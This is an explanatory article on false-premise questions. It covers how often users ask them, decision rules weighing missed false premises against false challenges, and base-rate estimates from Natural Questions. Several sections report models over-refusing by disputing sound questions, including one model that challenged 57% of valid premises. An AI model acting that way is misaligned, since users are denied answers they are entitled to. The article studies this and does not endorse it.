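# How often users ask false-premise questions, and when a language model should abstain

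## False premises, abstention and base rates

A false-premise question assumes something untrue. People ask search engines and chatbots such questions, often because they don't know the subject well. A language model can answer as though the assumption were true, or it can *abstain*, which means declining to answer or disputing the assumption. Which is better depends on how common these questions are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

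One example of a false-premise question is "what is the stock symbol for mars candy", from Natural Questions, a public collection of real Google queries that researchers use to test question-answering systems. Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021) explain in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* that it has no answer because Mars is not publicly traded and so has no stock symbol. The company was still family-owned in August 2026 (ConfectioneryNews, *Mars at 115*, 2026).

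A system could reply to this query by inventing a symbol. The obvious guess is MARS, but that ticker belongs to a space-company fund that began trading on March 5, 2026, according to Roundhill Investments' *MARS Space & Technology ETF*, so a user who acted on the guess would buy the wrong investment. A bare refusal ("this question is unanswerable") avoids that harm, but the user can't tell whether the symbol doesn't exist or the system failed to find it. A correction makes this clear by saying that there is no stock symbol for Mars candy. A more useful correction adds that Mars is family-owned, and that someone who wants shares in a chocolate maker could look at Hershey, which trades in New York as HSY, as The Hershey Company's *Hershey Reports Third-Quarter 2025 Financial Results* (2025) shows. This last reply requires guessing why the user asked.

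Older systems were unlikely to produce the correction because they copied their answers from a document, usually a Wikipedia article, and articles seldom mention what a company lacks.

### What a question presupposes

A *presupposition* is an assumption built into a question. By Belnap and Steel's definition, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, a question presupposes a statement if and only if it is logically necessary that the statement be true for the question to have a true answer. "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" presupposes that the meeting occurred. If it didn't, "yes" and "no" are both wrong, and the helpful reply is "the meeting did not take place". Most theorists call that a corrective answer, not a direct one. A correction is therefore a form of abstention, even though it may tell the user more than any direct answer could.

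Linguists identify presuppositions by the fact that they survive when a speaker negates a sentence or turns it into a question. "The King of France is bald" and "The King of France is not bald" both take for granted that France has a king. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) recounts the dispute over such sentences. Bertrand Russell held that the first is false, while P. F. Strawson argued that a sentence of this kind can lack a truth value altogether. A chatbot that answers "no" to a question can therefore confirm a false premise. If a user asks whether the Mars stock symbol has changed recently, for example, answering "no" falsely implies that Mars has one.

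Particular words carry presuppositions, and linguists call these words triggers. Kim and colleagues worked with several:

- **Question words.** "Who did Jane talk to?" presupposes that Jane talked to someone, and "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" presupposes that some linguist did.
- **The word "the".** "The stock symbol for Mars candy" presupposes that such a symbol exists and that there is only one.
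- **Verbs such as "discover", "find out" and "prove".** The real query "when was it discovered that the sun rotates" presupposes that the sun rotates. Put a falsehood after "discovered that" and the question presupposes the falsehood instead.

Kim and colleagues sampled 100 unanswerable queries and traced 30 to a presupposition that they could not verify. Question words triggered 19 of these presuppositions, "the" triggered 10, and a verb like "discover" triggered one. Questions with true assumptions contain the same words, so a program that looks for triggers can list what a question assumes, but it needs facts about the world to tell whether the assumptions hold.

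Some assumptions have no trigger in the question's wording. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) collected questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. One user asked how martial artists can punch a cement block without breaking their hand. The question doesn't state that the blocks are strong, but it makes little sense unless they are, and the most popular reply was that they aren't. Yu and colleagues admit that an asker could deny having assumed this. People who label questions by hand therefore disagree about some of them, and this disagreement affects every estimate of how common false premises are.

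### Four cases that are easy to confuse

Studies of unanswerable questions often put quite different failures under one label. Four of them need separating, because each calls for a different reply.

**The thing does not exist.** The Mars query is a *nonexistence question*. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created more than 62,000 of these cases by recombining pieces of real names into plausible fakes, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and discarding any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then tested six open-weight models of modest size. The models failed to abstain 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what the name meant, which assumes the thing exists. Strictly speaking, only the second question has a false premise, since "Does X exist?" can be truthfully answered "no".

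**A question can assume something false about a real thing.** For example, a Reddit user asked how power plants store current, but they don't store it. In a sample of 50 questions that annotators had marked as false-premise, Yu and colleagues found that only 6% had a false premise about whether something existed. Most of the others misdescribed something real, or claimed a causal link between two real facts where there was none. Fifty questions from one forum are weak evidence for a general rule, but they are a reason not to assume that a model that recognises invented names will also notice a muddled account of Newton's third law.

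**The source at hand cannot verify the premise.** Another query in Natural Questions asks where to buy a Japanese dwarf flying squirrel. Somebody may sell them, but Kim and colleagues counted a presupposition as verifiable only if the linked Wikipedia page stated or implied it, and this page did not mention squirrel sales. Yu and colleagues, who wanted premises that are false as a matter of general knowledge, remark that most premises in Natural Questions are not false in that sense. An honest reply would be "I could not confirm that anyone sells them", because the evidence does not show that nobody does.

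**The question is sound, but the model does not know the answer.** In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested five open-weight models on general questions, and they correctly answered between 28% and 42% of the answerable ones. A model that can't answer such a question should say so rather than tell the user that the question rests on a mistake. Wagner also found that a model's confidence, a common signal for deciding when to abstain, barely separated wrong answers to answerable questions from answers to unanswerable ones. A system that abstains whenever its confidence is low mostly catches questions whose answers the model doesn't know, and it may miss false premises.

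*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses "abstention" for any response that refrains from directly answering, from "I don't know" to a detailed account of what is wrong with the question. Its test collection includes questions with false premises, questions with no known answer, and questions that lack a crucial detail, such as a request for a dog's dose of medicine that leaves out the dog's weight. An overall abstention score from such a collection can't show how well a model handles false premises in particular.

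### Two errors, and the terms for measuring them

A system that must choose between answering and abstaining can make two errors. In a *missed false premise*, the system answers a false-premise question as if the premise were true. In January 2021, for example, Google answered "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" with "Thomas Edison", who was not a linguist. In a *false challenge*, the system disputes or declines to answer a *sound question*, one whose assumptions are all true. A chatbot would make this error if a user asked when people discovered the sun's rotation and it replied that the sun does not rotate.

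Missing a false premise and challenging a true one rarely do equal harm. The *cost ratio* is the harm from a missed false premise divided by the harm from a false challenge. If one missed premise does as much harm as five false challenges, the ratio is 5.

Many detectors score each question by how suspect it looks, and someone has to choose a *threshold*, the score above which the system abstains. With a threshold of 0.6, the system abstains on a question that scores 0.7 and answers one that scores 0.5. Lowering the threshold catches more false premises but also makes the system abstain on more sound questions. The next section derives the threshold from how harmful each kind of error is and how often false premises occur.

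If the scores are meant as probabilities, they should be *calibrated*, meaning that they match observed frequencies. For example, of the questions that a calibrated detector gives an 80% chance of having a false premise, 80% have one.

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen false-premise question as more suspect than a randomly chosen sound one. It doesn't depend on the threshold used to flag questions. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On the Reddit questions, Wagner measured AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.58 for the models' confidence in their own answers, which is close to chance. Simple classifiers that Wagner trained on the models' internal activations reached 0.69 to 0.73.

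AUROC measures how often a detector scores a false-premise question above a valid one, so it doesn't depend on how many of each kind a system receives. That makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but a developer can't tell from a good AUROC how many of the alarms will be false.

### The same detector at two base rates

The missing quantity is the *base rate*, the share of false-premise questions among all the questions a system receives. Suppose that 130 of 1,000 questions have a false premise, and that a detector catches 80% of these but also wrongly flags 20% of the sound questions. It catches 104 false-premise questions and flags 174 sound ones, so most of its alarms are wrong. If 500 of the 1,000 questions had a false premise, the same detector would raise 400 correct alarms and 100 wrong ones.

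| | 130 false premises in 1,000 | 500 false premises in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| False premises caught | 104 | 400 |
| False premises missed | 26 | 100 |
| Sound questions wrongly flagged | 174 | 100 |
| Sound questions answered | 696 | 400 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 37% | 80% |
| Share of all questions sorted correctly | 80% | 80% |

The detector and its overall accuracy are the same in both columns, so reporting only accuracy would hide the difference. Below a base rate of 20%, this detector raises more wrong alarms than correct ones.

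Without the detector, a system that answers every question as asked makes 130 errors in the first column, all of them missed false premises. With the detector it makes 200, because the detector prevents 104 of those misses but adds 174 false challenges. This is an improvement only if missing a false premise is more than about 1.7 times as bad as making a false challenge. In the second column, the detector cuts errors from 500 to 200, so almost anyone would use it.

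The lower base rate also hurts calibration. A developer who tested this detector on the half-false set would learn that a flagged question has an 80% chance of containing a false premise, and might have the chatbot challenge flagged questions confidently. At the lower base rate that chance is 37%, so the confident challenges would be wrong more often than right.

It is probably fair to assume that a detector flags a fifth of sound questions. A question usually carries several presuppositions, and Kim and colleagues' program extracted 134 valid ones from 53 questions. If a question has three true premises and a checker wrongly rejects each of them 7% of the time, independently, it will dispute about one sound question in five. Some systems do far worse. When Wagner instructed a model to check premises before answering, the rate of false challenges was 57%.

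The figure of 130 in 1,000 comes from Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*. They labelled a small sample of 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and judged that about 13% had a false premise. They expect the share to be higher in fields such as medicine and law, where lay users know less. When they weighted their test results to match the 13% share, simply answering the question did better than every method they tried for catching false premises. Their weighting treats the two errors as equally serious, so the result could reverse in a deployment where missing a false premise is the much worse mistake.

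Test sets for this problem often have false premises in half their questions, and some have them in every question. Real users, as far as anyone has measured, mostly ask questions without false premises. A method or threshold that a developer picks for its score on such a test set can therefore make a chatbot worse for its users.

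## How costs and frequency determine when to abstain

A system should challenge a question when answering it would do more harm, on average, than challenging it. This depends on three quantities: the probability *q* that the question has a false premise, given all the information available to the system; the harm *M* from missing a false premise; and the harm *A* from challenging a true one. The frequency of false premises affects the decision only through *q*.

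### The rule for a single question

Assume for now that the system answers every sound question correctly. If it answers as asked, it does harm only when the premise is false, so the expected cost is *qM*. If it challenges, it does harm only when the question is sound, so the expected cost is (1 − *q*)*A*. It should therefore challenge when

*qM* > (1 − *q*)*A*.

Adding *qA* to both sides gives *q*(*A* + *M*) > *A*, so the system should challenge when

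*q* > *A* / (*A* + *M*).

The threshold on the right-hand side equals 1 / (1 + *M*/*A*), so it depends only on how bad a missed false premise is relative to a false challenge. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a missed false premise is five times as bad, the threshold drops to about 17%, and the system should challenge some questions whose premises are probably true. If a missed false premise is only half as bad, the threshold rises to about 67%.

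*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule for any choice between two classes. It uses four costs, because even a correct decision can have one. For example, a user who learns that a premise is false still doesn't have the information they wanted. *M* is the extra harm of a missed false premise compared with a correct challenge, and *A* is the extra harm of a false challenge compared with a correct answer. Suppose a missed false premise costs 11, a correct challenge 1, a false challenge 2 and a correct answer 0. Then *M* is 10, *A* is 2, and the threshold is 2/12, again about 17%.

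Elkan warns that it is easy to measure these costs from different baselines by mistake. A developer might give a correct answer 1 point, and also subtract 1 point for a false challenge because the user missed that benefit. This counts one loss twice, which raises *A* from 1 to 2 and, with *M* = 5, raises the threshold from 17% to 29%. Elkan advises measuring benefits against the user's position before the system replies. A bare refusal then scores zero whether or not the question was sound, because the user learns nothing.

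Some mistakes in setting the baseline make the totals wrong without changing the threshold. In Elkan's example, a dataset of German loan applicants, the published cost to a bank of refusing a customer is 1 if the customer is good and 0 if the customer is bad, although the bank keeps its money in both cases. The threshold is still correct because it depends only on the difference between lending and refusing. But two groups of customers whose results actually differ by 8 units appear to differ by only 6. A developer who compares the total harm in two deployments with different shares of false premises could make the same mistake.

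### Where the frequency enters

Let π be the frequency of false-premise questions. Before the system looks at a particular question, *q* is simply π. Evidence about the question then moves *q* up or down. The evidence might be a detector's flag, or a search that finds no trace of the product the user mentions. Its strength is the *likelihood ratio*, *L*, which is how many times more often that evidence turns up with false-premise questions than with sound ones. Bayes' rule combines the two:

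*q* / (1 − *q*) = [π / (1 − π)] × *L*.

The rule for challenging was *qM* > (1 − *q*)*A*, or *q* / (1 − *q*) > *A*/*M*. Substituting gives a second form of the same rule, in which the system should challenge when

*L* > [(1 − π) / π] × (*A* / *M*).

On a test set where half the questions have a false premise, the first factor is 1. At a frequency of 13%, it is 0.87/0.13, or 6.7. A developer who tuned a cutoff on the half-false set must require evidence 6.7 times as strong in a deployment where 13% of questions have a false premise. The factor applies to the likelihood ratio, not to a score between 0 and 1. With equal costs, a detector whose probabilities are calibrated to the half-false set would need its cutoff raised from 50% to 87%.

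The costs set the threshold on a calibrated probability, and the frequency changes the probability. A cutoff needs to change with the frequency only when it applies to a raw score that doesn't yet take the frequency into account.

For a question with evidence of strength *L* = 10 and a cost ratio of 0.5, the threshold is 67% regardless of how common false premises are. If half of all questions have false premises, *q* is 91% and the system should challenge the premise. If 13% do, *q* is 60% and it should answer.

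Adjusting both the detector's probabilities and the threshold to account for how rare false premises are counts their frequency twice. Suppose both kinds of error are equally harmful and the detector's probabilities already reflect the 13% frequency. If the developer still raises the threshold to 87%, the system will answer a question with a 60% chance of a false premise, even though it should challenge any question above 50%.

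The detector from the previous section shows how much the frequency matters. It catches 80% of false premises and wrongly flags 20% of sound questions, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4, and the absence of a flag has a ratio of 20/80, or 1/4. Putting both likelihood ratios into the rule gives the range of cost ratios for which the detector is worth following.

| Frequency of false premises | Ignore the detector and answer everything if the cost ratio is below | Challenge even unflagged questions if the cost ratio is above |
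|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8 | 76 |
| 13% | 1.7 | 27 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 12 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 4 |

A chatbot that challenged every question would be useless, so a deployment whose cost ratio falls in the last column needs a better detector or a milder reply than a challenge.

The same arithmetic applies when a developer compares whole methods. Wang and colleagues scored replies from 1 to 5 on both kinds of question and averaged the scores, with weights of 0.13 for false-premise questions and 0.87 for sound ones. With those weights, a method has to gain 6.7 points on false-premise questions to offset each point it loses on sound ones. The scale allows a gain of at most 4 points, so a method that loses more than 0.6 of a point on sound questions can't raise the weighted average. This largely explains why plain answering scored highest in their comparison. If missing a false premise mattered five times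 as much, a gain of 1.3 points would offset each point lost.

### Adjusting a detector to a new frequency

If half the questions in a detector's training set had false premises, a developer can adjust its outputs to the frequency in actual use without retraining it. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the standard correction. The developer multiplies the detector's probability for each class by that class's frequency in use divided by its frequency in training, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

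Suppose the detector reports an 80% chance of a false premise, and the frequency of false-premise questions falls from 50% to 13%. The weight for a false premise becomes 0.8 × 0.13/0.5 = 0.208, and the weight for a sound premise becomes 0.2 × 0.87/0.5 = 0.348. The corrected probability is 0.208 / (0.208 + 0.348), or 37%, which matches the figure from counting alarms in the previous section. Elkan proves an equivalent formula for two classes.

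Often the developer doesn't know the new frequency. Saerens and colleagues describe two ways to estimate it without labelling any new questions. The older method works backwards from the share of questions that the detector flags. If it flags 27.8% of them, and is known to flag 80% of false-premise questions and 20% of sound ones, the frequency must be (27.8 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 13%. Their own method starts by guessing that the frequency is the same as in training. It uses that guess to correct each question's probability, averages the corrected probabilities to get a better guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing much.

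They tested both methods on artificial data. A small neural network learned from 500 cases in each of two classes, then classified sets of 1,000 in which one class made up between 10% and 90%. When that class made up 10%, the uncorrected network was right 90.1% of the time. The repeated correction raised this to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% the network reached when given the true frequency. The frequency estimates were rougher, averaging 14.7% for the 10% class with the repeated method and 18.1% with the older one.

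False-premise questions are harder to tell from sound ones than those two classes were to tell apart. When Wagner told Llama-3.1-8B to check premises, it disputed 74% of false-premise questions but also 57% of sound ones. With that model as the detector, the older method would divide by the difference between these rates, which is only 17 percentage points. An error of 2 points in the share of flagged questions would then move the estimated frequency by about 12 points, the full gap between 13% and 25%. Wagner measured each rate on 120 questions, so errors larger than 2 points are likely.

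Labelling a sample by hand is safer, but a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If 13 of 100 questions have a false premise, the true frequency could be anywhere from about 8% to 21% because of sampling error. The factor of 6.7 could therefore be as low as 4 or as high as 12.

Saerens and colleagues also mention that one can avoid estimating the frequency by choosing the rule that does best at the least favourable frequency. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the detector above is such a rule, because it gets 20% of each kind of question wrong whatever the frequency. But when 13% of questions have false premises, it makes more errors than answering everything would.

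### When the model may also get a sound question wrong

The derivation assumed that the model always answers sound questions correctly. Suppose instead that it does so with probability *p*. A direct answer is then correct with probability (1 − *q*)*p*, because the question must be sound and the model must answer it correctly.

Suppose a developer wants the model to answer only when it has at least a 75% chance of being right. The model gets 90% of sound questions right, and nothing about this question suggests whether its premise is true, so *q* is the frequency of false-premise questions. At a frequency of 13%, the chance of a right answer is 0.87 × 0.9, or 78.3%, so the model should answer. At 25%, the figure Wang and colleagues cite for the Reddit questions, the chance is 0.75 × 0.9, or 67.5%, so the model should abstain. The threshold is a frequency of 1 − 0.75/0.9, or 16.7%. For a model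 that gets only 80% of sound questions right, the threshold is about 6%.

The 75% requirement implies that a refusal is a quarter as bad as an error. C. K. Chow derived this relationship in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) for pattern-recognition systems that can refuse to classify an input. Suppose an error has a penalty of 1, a refusal has a penalty of *c*, and a correct answer has none. A system with confidence *x* in its best answer has an expected penalty of 1 − *x* if it answers and *c* if it refuses, so it should answer only when *x* is above 1 − *c*. When *c* is 0.25, the required confidence is 75%. Chow proved that, when the probabilities are exactly right, no other rule achieves a better trade-off between errors and refusals.

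Chow's rule depends only on whether the probability is above or below a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the required confidence is 80%, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. A developer can therefore use a detector that is badly calibrated at the extremes, as long as it puts questions on the correct side of the threshold.

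Chow's refusal is a neutral reply, like "I don't know". A chatbot can also challenge the premise, which carries a different risk. Suppose a correct challenge counts as a right reply, a false challenge counts as an error, and declining still counts as a quarter of an error. If a challenge is right with probability *q*, it beats declining only when *q* is above 75%. For the model that gets 90% of sound questions right, a direct answer beats declining only when *q* is below 16.7%.

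When the probability of a false premise is between those two values, the model should say only that it could not confirm the premise, without answering the question or calling the premise false. These two thresholds replace the single one from the first derivation. If 13% of questions have false premises, a flagged question has a 37% chance of having one, so it falls between the thresholds.

Keeping *q* and *p* separate also helps, because the combined chance of a right answer doesn't show the reason for abstaining. A question with *q* = 25% and *p* = 90% has a 67.5% chance of a right answer, and so does a question with a certainly sound premise and *p* = 67.5%. A helpful reply would mention a doubtful premise only for the first question.

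The two probabilities may also have to come from different sources. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish systems that screen inputs before they reach the model from systems that evaluate the model's output. A premise checker placed in front of a chatbot screens inputs and can estimate *q*, while a threshold on the chatbot's confidence evaluates output and mostly tracks *p*.

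Wagner tested a system that answered only if its answerability score and its confidence score each cleared a separate threshold. Wagner required evidence that the system would answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and let through at most half of the model's wrong answers. Under those limits, the two thresholds kept 12 of Llama-3.1-8B's 16 correct answers on the test set, while a confidence threshold alone kept only 5. A trained formula that merged the two scores into one number kept 13. Adding the answerability score appears to matter more than how the two scores are combined, although 16 answers are too few to rank the two ways of combining them.

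### Confidence targets

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to test scoring. It proposes adding to each question an instruction that states the confidence required to answer, *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points.

This penalty makes *t* the break-even point. If a model answers with confidence *x*, its expected score is *x* − (1 − *x*)*t* / (1 − *t*). Multiplying by 1 − *t* and simplifying gives *x* − *t*, so the model gains by answering only when *x* is above *t*.

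The paper lists penalties of 1 for *t* = 0.5, 2 for *t* = 0.75 and 9 for *t* = 0.9. The second penalty is a mistake and should be 3 (0.75/0.25). A penalty of 2 would encourage guessing at any confidence above 67%. A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses 3. It also describes an equivalent scheme that gives credit for abstaining. If an error scores 0 and abstaining earns 0.75 of a point, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident.

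If a model always answers sound questions correctly, its only possible error is missing a false premise, so the penalty for an error equals the cost ratio *M*/*A*. A required confidence of 75% then corresponds to a cost ratio of 3 and a threshold of 25% on *q*. At the same required confidence, a less accurate model has a lower threshold on *q* because it can also get sound questions wrong.

| Required confidence | Points lost for a wrong answer | Answer if *q* is below (model always right on sound questions) | Answer if *q* is below (model right on 90% of them) |
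|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 44% |
| 75% | 3 | 25% | 17% |
| 90% | 9 | 10% | never |

The top row describes most existing tests. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine use a main score that marks answers only as right or wrong. A model never scores higher by abstaining on these benchmarks, because there is no penalty for a wrong guess. *M* is therefore zero, and the threshold on *q* is 100%.

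The scheme has categories for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, but none for corrections of false premises. Kalai and colleagues concede that the categories are incomplete. A well-explained correction earns a point if the marker treats it as a correct answer, but 0 points, the same as "I don't know", if the marker treats it as an abstention. In the second case, the scheme gives no reward for explaining what is wrong with the question. Anyone who uses the scheme on false-premise questions must first decide how to score corrections. A later section covers whether models follow a stated target.

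### What fails when the assumptions don't hold

The rule needs calibrated probabilities. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a language model that runs on users' own devices and found that its confidence was near 100% almost regardless of whether it was right. On 110 false-premise questions, it confidently made up an answer 69.1% of the time. It refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions. Requiring 75% or even 90% confidence would do little here, since nearly every answer exceeds those thresholds.

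Larger models can be overconfident too. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions and stated the marking scheme in each prompt. When the scheme deducted 3 or 9 points for each error, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

When the probabilities are wrong but still put questions in roughly the right order, a developer can find the threshold by trial. SLDS LMU's *Empirical Thresholding*, a set of lecture slides from Munich, recommends measuring the total cost at many thresholds on held-out data and choosing the threshold with the lowest total. In its example, again about German loans, the formula gives a threshold of 75%, but the best measured threshold for one popular method is substantially different. For false premises, the held-out data must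 contain false-premise questions at the same frequency as in deployment, or the developer must reweight it. Otherwise the chosen threshold will be the best one for a different mix of questions than the model receives in deployment.

One threshold may not be enough if the estimated probabilities are too high for some kinds of question and too low for others. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show that no single threshold can reproduce the best decisions in that case, and suggest using one for each class. Separate thresholds for five types of land gave higher accuracy than Chow's rule at the same refusal rate on optical and radar images of farmland. But they chose the thresholds on the test data, which favours the method with more thresholds to adjust. A chatbot developer might still try separate thresholds for invented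 names and muddled causal claims, if there are enough labelled examples of each.

The frequency correction requires that only the mix of false-premise and sound questions change, as Elkan and Saerens et al. both state. Questions of each type must still resemble the training questions of that type.

In practice, the frequency of false premises seldom changes alone. A developer who moves a chatbot from general trivia to medicine also changes the kind of questions it gets. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash check individual premises without outside sources. It rejected 92% of the false premises in a set built from a general database and 93% in a set about cancer, but it also rejected 26% of the true premises in the first set and 67% in the second. A rejection is therefore weaker evidence that a premise is false in the cancer set, where its likelihood ratio is only 1.4, compared with about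 3.6 in the general set. Adjusting for the frequency of false premises doesn't correct for this difference.

Wagner's classifiers showed a similar drop in performance. They reached AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on a benchmark whose unanswerable questions use noticeably different words from the answerable ones, but only about 0.7 on the Reddit questions. For such cases, Hendrickx and colleagues recommend a separate kind of abstention called novelty rejection, in which a system declines inputs that are too unlike its training data.

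The costs are the hardest part to estimate. They vary from one question to the next. Similarly, in one of Elkan's examples, the cost of approving a fraudulent card payment depends on the size of the payment. Kalai and colleagues consider penalties based on real harms impractical, and this objection matters when setting thresholds for deployments.

A moderate error in the cost ratio does limited damage, though, because answering and challenging have nearly the same expected cost near the threshold. Suppose the true ratio is 5 and the developer uses 10. The threshold falls from 17% to 9%, and the system wrongly challenges questions with *q* between those values. Each such mistake adds, on average, less than half the cost of one false challenge. Assuming equal costs would be a worse error. The system would then answer a question with a 40% chance of a false premise, at an expected cost of 2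 false challenges, when challenging it would have an expected cost of 0.6.

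## How often search engine users ask false-premise questions

The main public evidence on false premises in web searches comes from Natural Questions, a collection of about 300,000 real Google queries, each paired with a Wikipedia page. Kwiatkowski and Collins (2019) introduced the dataset in *Natural Questions* and wrote that "many questions make false assumptions" or are too ambiguous for a concise answer, but they gave no number. Other researchers have since published two figures, about 21% and under 5%, which differ mainly in what they count and what they divide by.

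### How Google chose the queries

Google's researchers began with queries of at least eight words that several people had typed within a short period. They kept those that matched patterns typical of questions. For instance, a query could match by starting with "who", "when" or "where" followed by a word such as "did" or "can", or by naming several things along with a verb or an adjective. Most questions matched, except those beginning with "how to". The researchers then ran each remaining query through Google and kept it only if a Wikipedia page appeared in the top five results.

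These filters make the dataset a poor sample of searches. Someone who misremembers a film title and asks who directed it may be the only person to type that exact query, so requiring that several users typed the same query removes many one-off mistakes. The Wikipedia requirement probably removes many questions about things that don't exist, because an invented drug or product is unlikely to have an article.

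The length requirement, by contrast, probably raises the share of false premises. A search for "mars candy" assumes very little, while the eight-word query "what is the stock symbol for mars candy" assumes that there is a symbol. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry estimate that 82% of US queries have three words or fewer. A percentage from Natural Questions therefore describes long, question-like, fairly popular queries, and nobody knows whether the filters raise or lower the share of false premises overall.

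About 50 people labelled the dataset, spending an average of 80 seconds per question. They first judged each question by its wording alone and rejected 14%. Their instructions were to reject questions that were ambiguous, incomprehensible, opinion-seeking, not clearly a request for facts, or "dependent on clear false presuppositions". They then looked for answers to the remaining questions on the Wikipedia page and found none for another 37% of the dataset. Researchers call both groups, which total 51% of the dataset, unanswerable.

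The 14% is an upper limit only on the false premises that these annotators recognised just by reading the question. An annotator who doesn't know that Mars is family-owned would accept the question about its stock symbol as a good one, then find no symbol on the page and mark it as having no answer.

### The audit by Kim and colleagues

To estimate how often questions are unanswerable because of a presupposition, Kim and colleagues took a random sample of 100 unanswerable questions from the development set, the part of the data used to tune systems. All 100 were wh-questions (questions built on a word like "who", "what" or "where"), and none of the five annotators assigned to each question had found an answer. Two of the researchers then decided separately whether an unverifiable presupposition explained why each question had no answer.

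Both annotators said yes for 30 of the 100 questions. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.586, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If the kappa refers to this yes-or-no label, they disagreed on 20 questions and both said no for the other 50. The 30% is therefore a cautious count, because including every question that at least one annotator marked yes would raise it to 50%.

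The audit also found other reasons why a question had no answer:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable presupposition | 30% | what is the stock symbol for mars candy |
| Reference the system can't resolve | 9% | what kind of vw jetta do i have |
| Wrong page | 6% | when did the salvation army come to australia |
| Matter of taste | 3% | what is the perfect height for a model |
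| Premise too obvious for the page to state | 3% | where does how to make an american quilt take place |
| Answerable after all | 8% | when do other cultures celebrate the new year |
| Not a proper question | 3% | where do you go my lovely full version |

Kim and colleagues think that pointing to a failed presupposition could be partly informative for the four causes in the middle of the table, from unresolved references to obvious premises. Those four causes add up to 21%, but this figure is unrelated to the 21% that other researchers quote from the same paper.

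### What the 21% is a share of

The well-known figure comes from scaling the 30% down. Wh-questions make up about 69% of the development set, so Kim and colleagues multiplied 30% by 69% and got about 21%. Their abstract correctly describes this as a share of *unanswerable* questions. Since 51% of Natural Questions is unanswerable, the share of all its questions is

0.30 × 0.69 × 0.51 = 0.106, or about 11%.

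Wang and colleagues cite the 21% as the share of false-premise questions among natural questions in general. They compare it, and the 25% that CREPE reports for a Reddit forum, with their own 13% for ChatGPT conversations, which they present as much lower than earlier estimates. As a share of all questions, however, the Google figure is 11%. Both figures come from samples of 100, which are too small to distinguish 11% from 13%.

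The mistake matters for the decision rule. The detector from the earlier sections catches 80% of false-premise questions and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones. If 21% of questions had false premises, it would be barely worth using when both kinds of error are equally bad. At 11%, it is worth using only if missing a false premise is at least twice as bad as wrongly challenging a sound question.

The 11% is a rough estimate obtained by multiplication. It leaves out any unverifiable premises in the 31% of questions that aren't wh-questions, although these have presuppositions too. It also assumes that wh-questions are as common among the unanswerable questions as in the whole development set.

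The audit and the 51% figure are also based on different definitions of "unanswerable". The audit counted a question as unanswerable only if all five annotators found no answer, while the 51% comes from training data in which one person labelled each question. Fewer than 51% of questions would pass the stricter test, and those that pass may contain fewer unverifiable premises.

Changing one assumption at a time moves the result a good deal:

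| Assumption | Share of all questions with an unverifiable premise |
|---|---|
| As calculated above | 11% |
| Other questions have unverifiable premises as often as wh-questions | 15% |
| One annotator's "yes" is enough | 18% |
| Only 35% of questions pass the five-annotator test, and the rest have no unverifiable premises | 7% |

The 35% in the last row is only an illustration. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. With 30 cases in 100, the true rate among unanswerable wh-questions could be from about 22% to 40%, and this alone gives a range of 8% to 14% for the share of all questions.

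The calculation also leaves out any question for which an annotator found an answer. Four experts checked 139 of the longer answers and judged 10% to be wrong, so a few questions with false premises may have been counted as answerable.

### Unverifiable premises and false ones

In CREPE, Yu and colleagues estimate that less than 5% of the questions in Natural Questions have a false presupposition. Unlike Kim and colleagues, they don't count a premise as false just because a Wikipedia page fails to confirm it.

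A true premise can easily fail the Wikipedia test. The Salvation Army did come to Australia, but Google had paired that question with an article about the Safe Schools Coalition Australia, which didn't confirm it. Kim and colleagues classify this case as a wrong page, but a page on the right subject can also fail to confirm a true premise. One query asks who played David Brent's girlfriend in the comedy series *The Office*, and its linked page covers only the Christmas specials and doesn't establish that he has a girlfriend. Somebody who has watched the whole series could say whether he does.

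If both estimates are right, fewer than half of the unverifiable premises are false. This is approximate because the two teams define presuppositions differently. Yu and colleagues include assumptions that no particular word triggers, which an annotator looking for triggers could miss. They also give their figure in a footnote without a supporting count, so it deserves less weight than the audit.

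The relevant figure depends on where a system gets its answers. A system that answers from a single retrieved document, as many customer-service bots do, will encounter premises it can't confirm from that document at about the rate Kim and colleagues found. A chatbot with broad knowledge or web search can confirm many of these premises, so the figure under 5% is more relevant to it.

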